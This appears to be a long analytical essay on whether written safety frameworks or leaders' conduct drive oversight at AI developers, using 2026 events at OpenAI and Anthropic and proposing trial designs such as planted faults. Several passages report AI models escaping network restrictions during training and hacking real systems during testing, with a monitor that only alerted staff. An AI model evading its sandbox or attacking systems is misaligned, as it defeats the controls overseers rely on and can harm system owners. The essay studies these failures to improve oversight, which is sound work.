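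The researchers gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that staff used to be able to raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also dispute that the rules were clear, saying that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies for it "in real time". They argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

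Both sides could be partly right, since OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information but no settled rule about what an employee could tell an outside investigator whom the company had invited. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, argued that any judgment depended on what kind of information the three had mishandled, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to make one.

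Bayes' rule shows why the missing reason matters to the staff who remain. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the leaders put safety first. In a given year, leaders of either kind have a 7% chance of firing someone for a serious breach of confidentiality. Leaders who don't put safety first have a further 3% chance of firing someone for being too frank with an outside evaluator, which safety-first leaders would never do. If the engineer knows that the cause was a real breach, the estimate should stay at 50%, because both kinds of leader are equally likely to fire someone for that. If the engineer knows that the cause was frankness, the right conclusion is that the leaders don't put safety first. If the engineer knows only that someone was fired, the estimate should fall to 7 ÷ 17, or about 41%.

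That fall is modest, but the effect on behaviour could be larger. Someone who cannot tell which act got three colleagues dismissed may avoid every act that might have, including proper ones. This would happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The company may have good reasons for its silence, since employers often avoid discussing dismissals to protect people's privacy or prepare for a lawsuit. But it could stay silent about the case and still reduce the uncertainty by publishing rules on what staff may share with outside evaluators, as the three researchers requested. They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR. That has not happened, and in November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

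The evidence that staff are afraid is thin. It comes from three dismissed employees, who have an interest in how others see their dismissal. No survey of OpenAI's staff is public. Before the dismissals, 394 employees had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that many were willing to take a position on the speed of AI development. But Altman had also supported a slower pace, so signing may not have taken much courage.

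### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned at about the same time. His case bears directly on the value of documents because he wrote some of the most important ones. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the drafting of its current frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He explained why he resigned in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October.

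The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes the essay in detail. Robinson agrees with others who have left that AI developers are not nearly careful enough, but he thinks the underlying cause is the culture rather than particular rules or laws. OpenAI is proud of what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, then finding and fixing its problems. Robinson argues that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that these grow as the models become more capable. He points out that Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, considers a catastrophic loss of control a real risk in the near future. Robinson writes that if this is true, the time for trial and error is over.

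*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, describing a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". He was blunter in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. In response to his essay, OpenAI said it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

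Robinson's opinion deserves some weight because he was the main author of a safety framework in his former job, yet concluded that frameworks were not central to the problem. People tend to overrate the importance of what they produce. But his conclusion may also be self-serving, since when a company with a good framework still behaves carelessly, the person who wrote it would find it more comfortable to blame the culture than the framework.

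His proposed remedies also fit poorly with his diagnosis. He wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Those industries have cautious cultures, but they also have detailed written procedures, licences, and inspectors who can shut down operations. An AI company that copied them would have many more enforceable documents than OpenAI has now. Robinson's essay therefore gives more support to the view that conduct and documents depend on each other than to the view that conduct matters most.

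Some of his evidence concerns recruitment, which leaders control directly. He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power, or of risk control in finance. The company could easily check this claim and say so if it is wrong, which makes it more useful than a general complaint that the culture is broken. Boeing's record shows that hiring such people would not be enough by itself.

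Robinson also mentions a failure that had little to do with anyone's attitude. After OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, a model in training got around its network restrictions. OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but the system only alerted staff. Controls that work without anyone's goodwill are the strongest argument for structure over conduct, but somebody has to test them regularly, and whether that person gets the time depends on what leaders consider important.

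### Ethics staff before and after ChatGPT

Others had made Robinson's complaint about launches before. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development, and found that companies' policies, daily practices and results were disconnected from each other. The workers described three obstacles. Their companies organised work around product launches, which left little room for ethics. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff needed to get things done. People who raised problems therefore took considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

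Like the interviews by Rakova and colleagues, these come from people who work on the problem and probably notice it more than others do. They also describe ordinary technology companies as they were before most frontier safety frameworks existed. Two of the three obstacles are things leaders do, but the third, rewards for measurable results, is often written into formal targets, so the study is not clear evidence for either side.

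The obstacle of reorganisation has become easier to see since then. Gizmodo lists some of the changes at OpenAI. The Superalignment team closed in May 2024. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for highly capable AI, left that October, and Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health, left about a year later. In February 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team, apparently the successor to Superalignment. An engineer who had built trust with one of these teams would have had to start again with somebody else, regardless of the written policy on raising concerns.

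High turnover does not prove a bad culture, however. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and other employers want them. Leike, for example, went to Anthropic. A company that hired more of them than its rivals would lose more of them, even if it treated them well.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a written threshold with a visible consequence. The threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research, and it applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment based on access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

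Five days later, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

Without the policy, Anthropic could have treated METR's estimate as an interesting number to acknowledge or ignore. The written threshold gave outsiders a specific question to ask and made the company's silence more awkward. If the threshold had covered only observed acceleration, and not expected acceleration as well, Anthropic could have continued to say that it had not met it.

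But the order of events doesn't prove that METR's assessment, or even the safety policy, caused the statement. Anthropic made it in an amended filing for a planned public share sale. Companies that mislead investors in such filings face serious legal penalties, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the statement anyway. If so, the episode is still evidence for written rules, but the effective rules were in securities law rather than the company's own policy.

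Leaders' conduct also contributed, because METR could publish its assessment only after Anthropic let it see internal data. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it leaves readers having to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check it.

In February, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The company argued roughly that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, less careful companies would set the pace. Whether or not the argument is right, the leaders who had made the commitment were able to withdraw it before it required any sacrifice from them. Because they could rewrite it at will, the commitment is weaker evidence of their priorities than an enforceable one would have been.

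The two episodes are easier to reconcile if a document's power depends on what it requires. A threshold that obliges a company to make a statement remained in place, while one that might have obliged it to stop work was dropped. Anthropic at least made the change openly, so staff who had joined because of the old commitment could see that it was gone.

Anthropic has lost staff over safety as well. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September with a warning about human extinction. Believing that the technology is extremely dangerous is different from believing that managers respond badly to alerts, and someone could believe the first at a company with excellent managers. News reports often list resignations for these two reasons together.

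### Leavers, silence and missing comparisons

Much of what outsiders know about leaders' conduct comes from people who resigned or lost their jobs, and they are not typical employees. The number of public resignations is also a poor measure of how many staff share the complaint. For example, two companies might each have 5,000 employees. In the first, 4% of staff have lost faith in how leaders treat warnings, and one in 50 of these resigns publicly. In the second, 40% have lost faith, but only one in 500 of these resigns publicly, because most of them fear a lawsuit or would lose valuable shares by leaving. Each company has four public resignations, although the complaint is ten times as common in the second.

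Money also complicates the testimony, mainly by affecting who speaks. The public hears more from senior people whose shares have vested than from junior staff or contractors, who may have seen more of what happens to an ordinary alert. When Robinson's essay appeared, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News accused him of discovering his conscience after making his fortune, and one reader wanted such essays to disclose how much stock the writer had sold. Disclosure would be useful, but as a defender replied, being able to afford to speak doesn't make someone's statement false.

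Even insiders have to guess why their colleagues leave. Fortune (2024) asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, about a series of departures from the company's safety teams. He suspected that the others, like him, believed OpenAI was not ready for the systems it was close to building, but he could not speak for all of them.

Companies' silence creates a different bias. They publish their safety policies but not records of the meetings in which executives apply them. If an executive postpones an experiment after hearing a doubt, outsiders usually don't find out, but an executive who dismisses a doubt may be described in a resignation letter. The public record therefore shows mostly leaders' worst conduct. Readers who haven't seen the same leaders behave well may conclude that good policies keep failing because of bad leaders. People also tend to overrate leaders' influence, as Meindl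 and his colleagues described, which would strengthen that impression.

Documents and leaders' conduct also changed together, so their effects are very hard to separate. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI stopped work on the model behind the Hugging Face incident, expanded its monitoring, began to rewrite its rules for escalating alerts, shelved a launch, dismissed three safety researchers and agreed to let outside assessors in. If its staff report alerts faster or slower in 2027, supporters of every view will be able to cite one of these events as the explanation.

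None of these episodes has a proper comparison case either. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra under a different chief executive, or whether the same executives would have released it without a written standard. The closest comparison is with other developers. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. SaferAI had scored Anthropic's framework far above OpenAI's and Meta's for culture, yet all three companies had failures of the same general kind, which suggests that a better-written framework did not prevent them. But the disclosures don't show how many tests each company ran, how serious the failures were or how quickly staff reacted, so they don't allow a fair comparison. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no such incidents,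 or may not have looked for them.

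## How to test which matters more

To separate the effects of written rules and leaders' conduct, a researcher would have to change each one independently and count something staff do. Researchers have used most of the necessary methods in other workplaces.

### The equation

Let Y be a measure of oversight, such as the share of faults that a team reports. L stands for leaders' conduct and D for documents, and in the simplest case each is 0 or 1. L is 1 if the team's manager asks about open alerts every week and follows up the answers. D is 1 if a written rule requires the team to record and resolve every alert. Then

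Y = a + bL + cD + d(L × D) + error

Here *a* is the share reported when a team has neither better conduct nor the rule, *b* is what better conduct alone adds, *c* is what the rule alone adds, and *d* is the extra gain or loss when a team has both. The error term covers everything else, including luck.

People who think conduct matters more expect *b* to be larger than *c*, while people who think written rules matter more expect the opposite. Those who think each depends on the other expect a large positive *d*, and in the strongest version of their view *b* and *c* are both zero. A negative *d* would mean that conduct and rules can replace each other.

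*b* is the effect of conduct only where no rule exists, but it is easy to misread as the effect of conduct in general. In the invented launch-week figures used earlier, *b* is 10 but *d* is 35, so a researcher who reported only *b* would make managers look much less important than they are where the rule exists.

### Equal doses

Conduct and rules have no common unit, so a researcher can compare *b* with *c* fairly by giving both changes the same budget, in money or staff time.

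Suppose the budget is 10 hours per team each quarter. The conduct package takes 6 hours for six half-hour feedback sessions between a manager and a coach, and 4 hours for six rounds of five-minute interviews with four team members, counting both people's time in each meeting. The rule package takes 5 hours to train 10 people for half an hour each, and 5 hours to record 20 alerts at 15 minutes each. Both packages take the same time, but if the rule holds up a launch for a week, the loss is far greater than the hours spent on it. The researcher should therefore also count days of delay and report what each package gained per day lost.

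Comparing coaching and the rule at one time budget may not be enough, because the ranking can change with the number of hours spent. With 10 hours, coaching might add 15 points and the rule 10, but with 20 hours, coaching might add 18 points and the rule 20.

Many studies avoid the problem by comparing the effect of one standard deviation of each influence. But the size of a standard deviation depends on how much that influence varies in the sample. If every team has nearly the same policy and the managers differ a lot, one standard deviation is a much smaller change in policy than in conduct, so conduct will usually look stronger.

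### Why ordinary surveys mislead

A survey is the cheapest way to study the question, but it tends to make conduct look more important because one policy usually covers the whole company, while managers differ from team to team. Suppose a new rule raises reporting by 30 points in every team, and the better managers add another 10 points in theirs. A survey inside the company would show only the 10-point difference between teams, which comes from managers. It would miss the rule's 30-point effect because every team has the rule.

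Edmondson's remarks in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* are open to this objection. She considers the way hospital staff treat errors to be a trait of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and says, "It's not an 'organizational culture' effect." Her research shows that wards in the same hospital can differ a great deal, but since those wards presumably shared hospital-wide policy, it can't show that the policy has little effect.

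Researchers can study the effect of policy by comparing companies, but companies also differ in size, pay, products and regulators. The 12 AI developers with published frameworks are also too few, since they provide only 12 values of D. In addition, the companies with the most careful leaders may also write the strictest rules.

Surveys also tend to ask the same person about the leader and the result. Suppose managers' conduct and safety climate are unrelated, but half the variation in people's ratings of each comes from how happy they generally are at work. The two ratings will have a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would consider strong evidence.

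A new measure of leadership in AI-enabled work has this weakness. In *Measuring AI Leadership*, Akben and Coyne (2026) developed 108 questions about 36 kinds of behaviour. Several of these behaviours are close to those in the conduct argument, including questioning an AI system's assumptions, making it safe to disagree with its output, treating mistakes as a chance to learn, and enforcing ethical limits when this requires sacrifice. Akben and Coyne tested the questions on 601 team leaders, giving each of three separate groups a portion of the questions.

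Among leaders who answered questions about openness and psychological safety, their scores explained 24% of the variation in how they rated their AI security and risk management, on top of the 11% that older measures explained. But the leaders rated both their own behaviour and the results in the same survey, so those who think highly of themselves may also think highly of their organisation's security. On average they gave themselves 5.75 out of 7 for making it safe to voice doubts about AI, and their teams might rate them differently.

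Akben and Coyne did check for one kind of bias by adding three questions about favourite colours, which should be unrelated to leadership. These questions could detect people who tend to agree with everything, but not people with a flattering view of their own management. They used the check to see whether their scales differed from older ones, not to correct the link with security. They ask for later studies to use ratings from team members and other observers. The scale could be a good way to measure L if engineers answered it about their managers, although the exact wording of the questions isn't public.

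A third problem is that good teams may produce good leaders. A manager whose engineers investigate every alert has little reason to lose patience with them. Measuring conduct first and results later helps a little. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a study of 54 Belgian nursing teams that surveyed how well head nurses' actions matched their words and examined error reporting six months later. The delay makes it less likely that the error reports influenced the ratings, but a team that was already careful when its leader was rated will probably still be careful six months later.

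### Measuring the documents separately

Few surveys measure documents. *When Technology Isn't Enough* (Bach, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. This study from DNV, a risk-management company based in Norway, examined cybersecurity culture in two countries. Three of its 62 questions covered "governance", meaning what staff know about the written policies, what they think of them and how they use them. A separate question covered whether the business had made cybersecurity awareness a priority over the past year. An AI company could also ask about its documents separately from the priorities staff perceive.

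However, the governance questions measure familiarity with a policy, which depends on a person's job. In the first country, managers scored higher than other staff, though only 16 of the 174 respondents there were managers. Permanent employees scored higher than external ones, who often had no access to the company's internal systems. If reporting were higher among people who knew the policy well, the cause might be the policy, their position, or a manager who had explained it to them. To measure a document's effect, a researcher has to record which document applied to each team as well as who remembers it.

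The pilot also included an accidental experiment. The second country had a rule against links in emails, but the survey invitation contained one, and some recipients reported it as phishing. The response rate there was 30%, compared with 67% in the first country. Staff seem to have followed the rule even though other parts of the company, including some senior managers, were still sending them genuine emails with links. This is a small piece of evidence that a simple written rule can guide behaviour when leaders contradict it. But reporting a suspicious email takes one click and carries much less risk than challenging a launch.

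The two countries' results in the company's phishing tests would help, but the article is inconsistent about them. Bach and colleagues write that they chose the first country because it had done better than others and the second because it had done worse. Later they suggest why the second did well and the first did badly.

The pilot interviews suggest another limit of surveys. Everyone in the second country and most people in the first said they would be comfortable reporting a security concern, but nearly all had only ever reported suspicious emails, and many were unsure what else was worth reporting. Their stated willingness is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with an ambiguous alert.

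### When better teams report more errors

Counting real reports avoids relying on stated intentions but creates a different problem. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) set out to test whether well-led hospital units made fewer drug errors. Trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two hospitals over six months, using daily chart reviews, visits, and confidential reports from staff. The units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days.

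Contrary to her expectation, units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. She concluded that staff in these units were probably more willing to report errors and did not necessarily make more.

Two details support this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 among errors that came to light only because staff reported them, but only 0.31 and not statistically significant among errors that investigators also found in the charts, where staff had less control over which errors were found. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, also observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit.

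Still, eight units is a very small sample, and a survey score for willingness to report correlated more weakly with detected errors (0.55, not statistically significant). Edmondson acknowledges that the study cannot separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed.

The arithmetic behind the problem is simple:

reports = faults × share of faults reported

Counting reports in an AI company before and after a change in conduct or rules can mislead, because the change may affect both the number of faults and the share that staff reveal. For example, a careless team with 100 faults that reports 20% of them produces 20 reports, while a careful team with 50 faults that reports 60% produces 30. An executive who judged the teams by their report counts would wrongly conclude that the careless team had fewer faults.

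### Planting harmless faults

A researcher can measure how often staff report faults by planting some and counting how many get reported. If staff report 10 of 25 planted faults, the reporting rate is 40%, however many real faults the team has. Companies already do something similar when they send staff fake phishing emails.

At an AI company, the researcher might insert an alert from an isolated copy of a model, or a test summary whose figures don't match the underlying log. Staff would agree beforehand that such items may appear during the year, without knowing when or in what form. A small group outside the team would keep a list of every item and withdraw any that was about to affect a real decision.

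People have to notice a fault before they can report it, so the share reported depends on both steps. If 60% of staff open a planted alert and two-thirds of those report it, the share is 40%. A rise to 55% could come from more people opening the alert (about 83%, with two-thirds still reporting it) or from more of those who open it reporting it (about 92% of the 60%). Activity logs can show which step changed. That would help explain how a manager's conduct affects reporting, because the manager's questions might mainly affect noticing, while the manager's responses might mainly affect speaking up.

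The test also needs items with nothing wrong in them, to show whether staff are judging what they report. Bach and colleagues point out that under a rule like DNV's ban on links, staff may report every email with a link without judging whether it is dangerous. A team that reports 80% of the faulty items is checking carefully if it reports only 10% of the sound ones, but if it reports 70% of the sound ones, it is forwarding nearly everything.

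Planted faults may lead engineers to dismiss a real alert as another test. If a team gets 20 real alerts and two planted ones in a quarter, each alert has a 9% chance of being planted. With 20 planted ones, the chance would be 50%, and engineers would reasonably start to wonder whether each alert was real. The researcher should therefore plant few faults per team and use many teams.

### Vignettes

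The cheapest experiment uses short stories. Engineers read about an alert before a launch, then say what they would do. The researcher randomly varies the company's policy and the executive's reply, so one questionnaire is enough to estimate *b*, *c* and *d*. The stories can also include a policy that no company has adopted, or an executive who humiliates the engineer, which would be unethical to arrange in real life.

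The main weakness of vignettes is that people describe what they would like to do, not necessarily what they would do with an angry executive in front of them and a bonus at risk. Vignettes may also overstate the effect of written policy, because participants read it a minute before they decide, whereas a real engineer may have last seen it during training two years ago. Researchers could reduce these problems by playing a recording of the executive's reply and showing participants the policy a week earlier, among other material. Even then, vignettes are better for choosing which questions and rules to test in a company than for predicting the size of their effects.

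### Randomising teams

A trial inside a company is much more convincing. The researcher randomly assigns whole teams, because everyone in a team has the same manager and works on the same alerts. In a two-by-two design, a quarter of the teams get coaching for their manager, a quarter get the new rule, a quarter get both, and the rest carry on as before.

Suppose that staff normally report 40% of planted faults and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. The usual standards are 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, and a 5% significance level. If each person meets one planted fault and everyone acts independently, each condition needs

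n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170 people

People in a team don't act independently, though. They share a manager and talk to each other, so the tenth member adds less information than the first. The intra-team correlation measures how similarly teammates behave. With teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the researcher has to multiply the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. Each condition then needs 323 people, or 33 teams.

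Using larger teams would help only to a limited extent. With teams of 20, the trial would need 493 people per condition, or 25 teams, and it would need at least 17 teams per condition however large the teams were. The requirement also depends heavily on the correlation. A value of 0.2 would raise it from 33 teams to 48. A pilot study should therefore estimate the correlation first, and the full trial should recruit a few spare teams in case some are lost when companies reorganise.

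Comparing coaching with no coaching requires 66 teams in total. The two-by-two design can test the rule with the same 66 teams, because every team counts in both comparisons. Other quantities are also of interest besides the average effects of coaching and the rule.

| What the researcher wants to detect | Teams needed in a two-by-two trial |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 15 points, for coaching or for the rule | 66 |
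| A difference of 15 points between those two effects | 132 |
| An interaction of 15 points | 264 |
| A difference of 5 points between the effects of coaching and the rule | about 1,190 |

Detecting the interaction takes four times as many teams because the interaction is the difference between what coaching adds with the rule and what it adds without the rule. Each of these estimates comes from only half the teams, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. A huge interaction would be easier to detect, and the 35-point one in the invented launch-week example would take only about 50 teams.

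The comparison in the second row shows which matters more. In this design, the difference between the two average effects depends only on the teams that got coaching alone and those that got the rule alone. A company interested only in this comparison could put every team in one of these two groups, and 66 teams would again be enough to detect a 15-point difference. But it would learn nothing about the interaction, or about whether either package was better than doing nothing.

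These numbers are large for a frontier developer, since 264 teams of 10 is 2,640 people, but not for a multinational. The Sandoz trial of one-to-one meetings covered about 1,000 teams. Smaller trials can still detect big effects. With 13 teams per group, as in Zohar and Polachek's experiment, a researcher could reliably detect a rise from 40% to about 63%.

Spillover can occur even in a randomized trial, because managers talk to each other and engineers change teams. If a fifth of the uncoached teams pick up the new habits, a true effect of 15 points will look like 12, and the trial will need about 103 teams instead of 66. Assigning whole departments would reduce spillover but leave fewer units to compare.

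The effects of the rule and the coaching can also be hard to separate. A hostile manager may introduce the new rule badly, and a coached manager may start enforcing an old one, so the researcher has to check what each team received. A trial within one company can estimate the effect of team managers but not of the chief executive, because all the teams have the same one.

### When leaders change and the policy stays

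Researchers who study chief executives usually rely on job changes they did not arrange. If an executive moves to another company and the same decisions follow, the executive may be the cause. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top managers across about 600 large US firms. The study first accounted for each firm's lasting characteristics, the year, and finances such as cash flow, then added the managers' identities. This increased the explained share of variation in firms' decisions by more than four percentage points on average. The increase was about 11 points for the number of acquisitions but only two for borrowing.

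Firms don't choose their leaders at random, and Bertrand and Schoar state that they were not estimating a causal effect. A board that has already decided to buy other companies may hire someone known for doing so. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) tested this by looking at departures unrelated to the firm's situation, such as a death. Firms' policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but they changed unusually much after departures connected with the firm's situation, which suggests that boards often choose a leader to suit a new direction.

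The statistics may be at fault too. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the original analysis and mostly got weaker results. They then randomly reassigned managers in the data to firms where those managers had never worked, and got results about as strong as with the real data.

Other researchers still find that chief executives have a large effect on performance. Quigley and Graffin (2017) used a different statistical method and attributed about 22% of the variation to them. The same method attributed only 0.1% to them when random numbers replaced the real results. This check is less demanding than shuffling the managers, because random numbers lack the drifts over several years that a manager's time at a real company can match by chance. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) found that the estimated effect depends on the sample and falls markedly after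 a standard statistical correction.

All these studies concern finance and performance, and they measure who the leader is rather than what the leader does. The method could still work for oversight if a researcher used it on team managers within one AI company. Each time a manager left for a personal reason, such as parental leave or a partner's new job, the team would get a different manager under the same policy. The researcher could compare the share of planted faults reported before and after, then shuffle the managers' names to see whether the result disappeared. Such departures are rare, so the data would take years to collect.

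The reverse design keeps the leaders and changes the rule. DNV had a natural opportunity for this when one country banned links in emails while the company's top management stayed the same for everyone. But companies tend to introduce rules after something has gone wrong, when leaders are also paying more attention and results would probably improve anyway. For example, if a team's reporting rate normally moves between 30% and 50%, and the company introduces a rule after a month at 30%, the next month will usually look better even if the rule is useless.

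Introducing a change gradually is safer. If a company can install a new release lock for only five teams a month, it can choose the order at random and compare the teams that have the lock with those still waiting.

### Meetings, messages and outside observers

Each of these field studies needs a measure of leaders' conduct that doesn't depend on their opinions of themselves. For example, researchers can review recordings of launch meetings and messages about alerts, and mark whether a manager asked about the schedule or the open alerts, asked for proof of danger, thanked the person who raised the problem, or acted on it.

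Two people should mark the messages separately, without knowing which managers had coaching. If they agree on 85% of messages, and would agree on 60% by chance, they have achieved (85 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60), or 63%, of the possible agreement beyond chance. AI models could mark far more messages than people can, but the researcher would have to check a sample by hand.

Written records are incomplete, however. Managers who know that someone is studying their messages may deliver rebukes in person instead. Questions that nobody asked are also harder to code, though comparing the list of open alerts with the meeting minutes would reveal some of these omissions.

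An observer in the room can see more. The researcher who ranked the eight hospital units is a good model because that person didn't know the survey answers or the error rates. The outside assessors who have begun to work inside AI companies mainly examine models and safeguards, but they could also record how managers respond to warnings. Watching two one-hour meetings in each of 66 teams over 12 weeks would take 11 hours a week, which one or two people could manage.

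The assessors' presence would change some meetings, probably for the better. They should therefore visit all the groups equally often, on dates drawn at random, and two of them should sometimes rate the same meeting to check that they agree. They should also be independent of the company, because an assessor who needs its permission to return next year has a reason to be kind about its executives. A company that can remove confidential details from a report could also remove the most revealing meeting. Publishing the study plan in advance would make such omissions easier to spot.

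Observing and coding managers' conduct cannot establish causation on its own, because nobody has assigned the conduct at random. These methods are most useful inside a randomised trial of coaching, where they can show whether the coaching changed what managers did.

### What each view predicts

The best practical design is probably a two-by-two trial of coaching and the rule that measures the share of planted faults staff report. Coaching and the rule would take equal staff time, and observers would check what managers did. The table gives invented results for this trial. In each row, staff report 40% of planted faults when their team has neither coaching nor the rule.

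| Coaching only | Rule only | Both | *b*, *c* and *d* | View that the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 58% | 15, 3, 0 | Conduct matters more |
| 43% | 55% | 58% | 3, 15, 0 | Written rules matter more |
| 43% | 43% | 61% | 3, 3, 15 | Each depends on the other |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 15, 15, −13 | Either can replace the other |
| 41% | 41% | 42% | 1, 1, 0 | None, or both packages were too weak |

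A single trial would answer the question only for the conduct and the rule it tested. In the same company, a page of principles might produce the result in the first row and a locked release system the result in the second. The measurement would also be worth repeating a year later, after some managers have left, because part of the case for documents is that they last.

### Ethical and legal limits

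No responsible company would randomly assign managers to punish people for raising concerns, so the comparison group has to get ordinary management. A trial can therefore measure the benefit of improving conduct but not the harm of making it worse. The law places a similar limit on trials of written rules. A large developer in California cannot suspend its published safety framework for half its teams, so it can only test additional rules.

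Proper consent is harder to get at work than in a laboratory. An engineer may find it hard to refuse a study that the head of research supports, and European data-protection regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to an employer's request. An outside ethics committee should review the plan, and the researchers should collect consent without telling managers who refused. No individual's results should reach a manager or affect a performance review, because an engineer punished for missing a planted fault would learn the lesson the trial is supposed to prevent. Advance warning will make some people in every group more alert, which may reduce the difference between groups, but secret tests could damage the trust under study.

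Recordings raise legal problems. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, and a company's lawyers may worry that recordings of executives dismissing warnings will be used in a lawsuit. Agreeing to delete the recordings after coding would reduce that worry, but not if a court or regulator has ordered the company to preserve its documents, as several states ordered OpenAI to do after the Hugging Face incident.

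Planted faults must also stay out of official records. SB 53 requires large developers to tell their boards about employees' reports, and a false alert in that system could mislead directors or, worse, a regulator. The people who keep the list of planted faults need the authority to withdraw one immediately. If researchers find a real danger during the trial, they must report it at once, even if that spoils the comparison.
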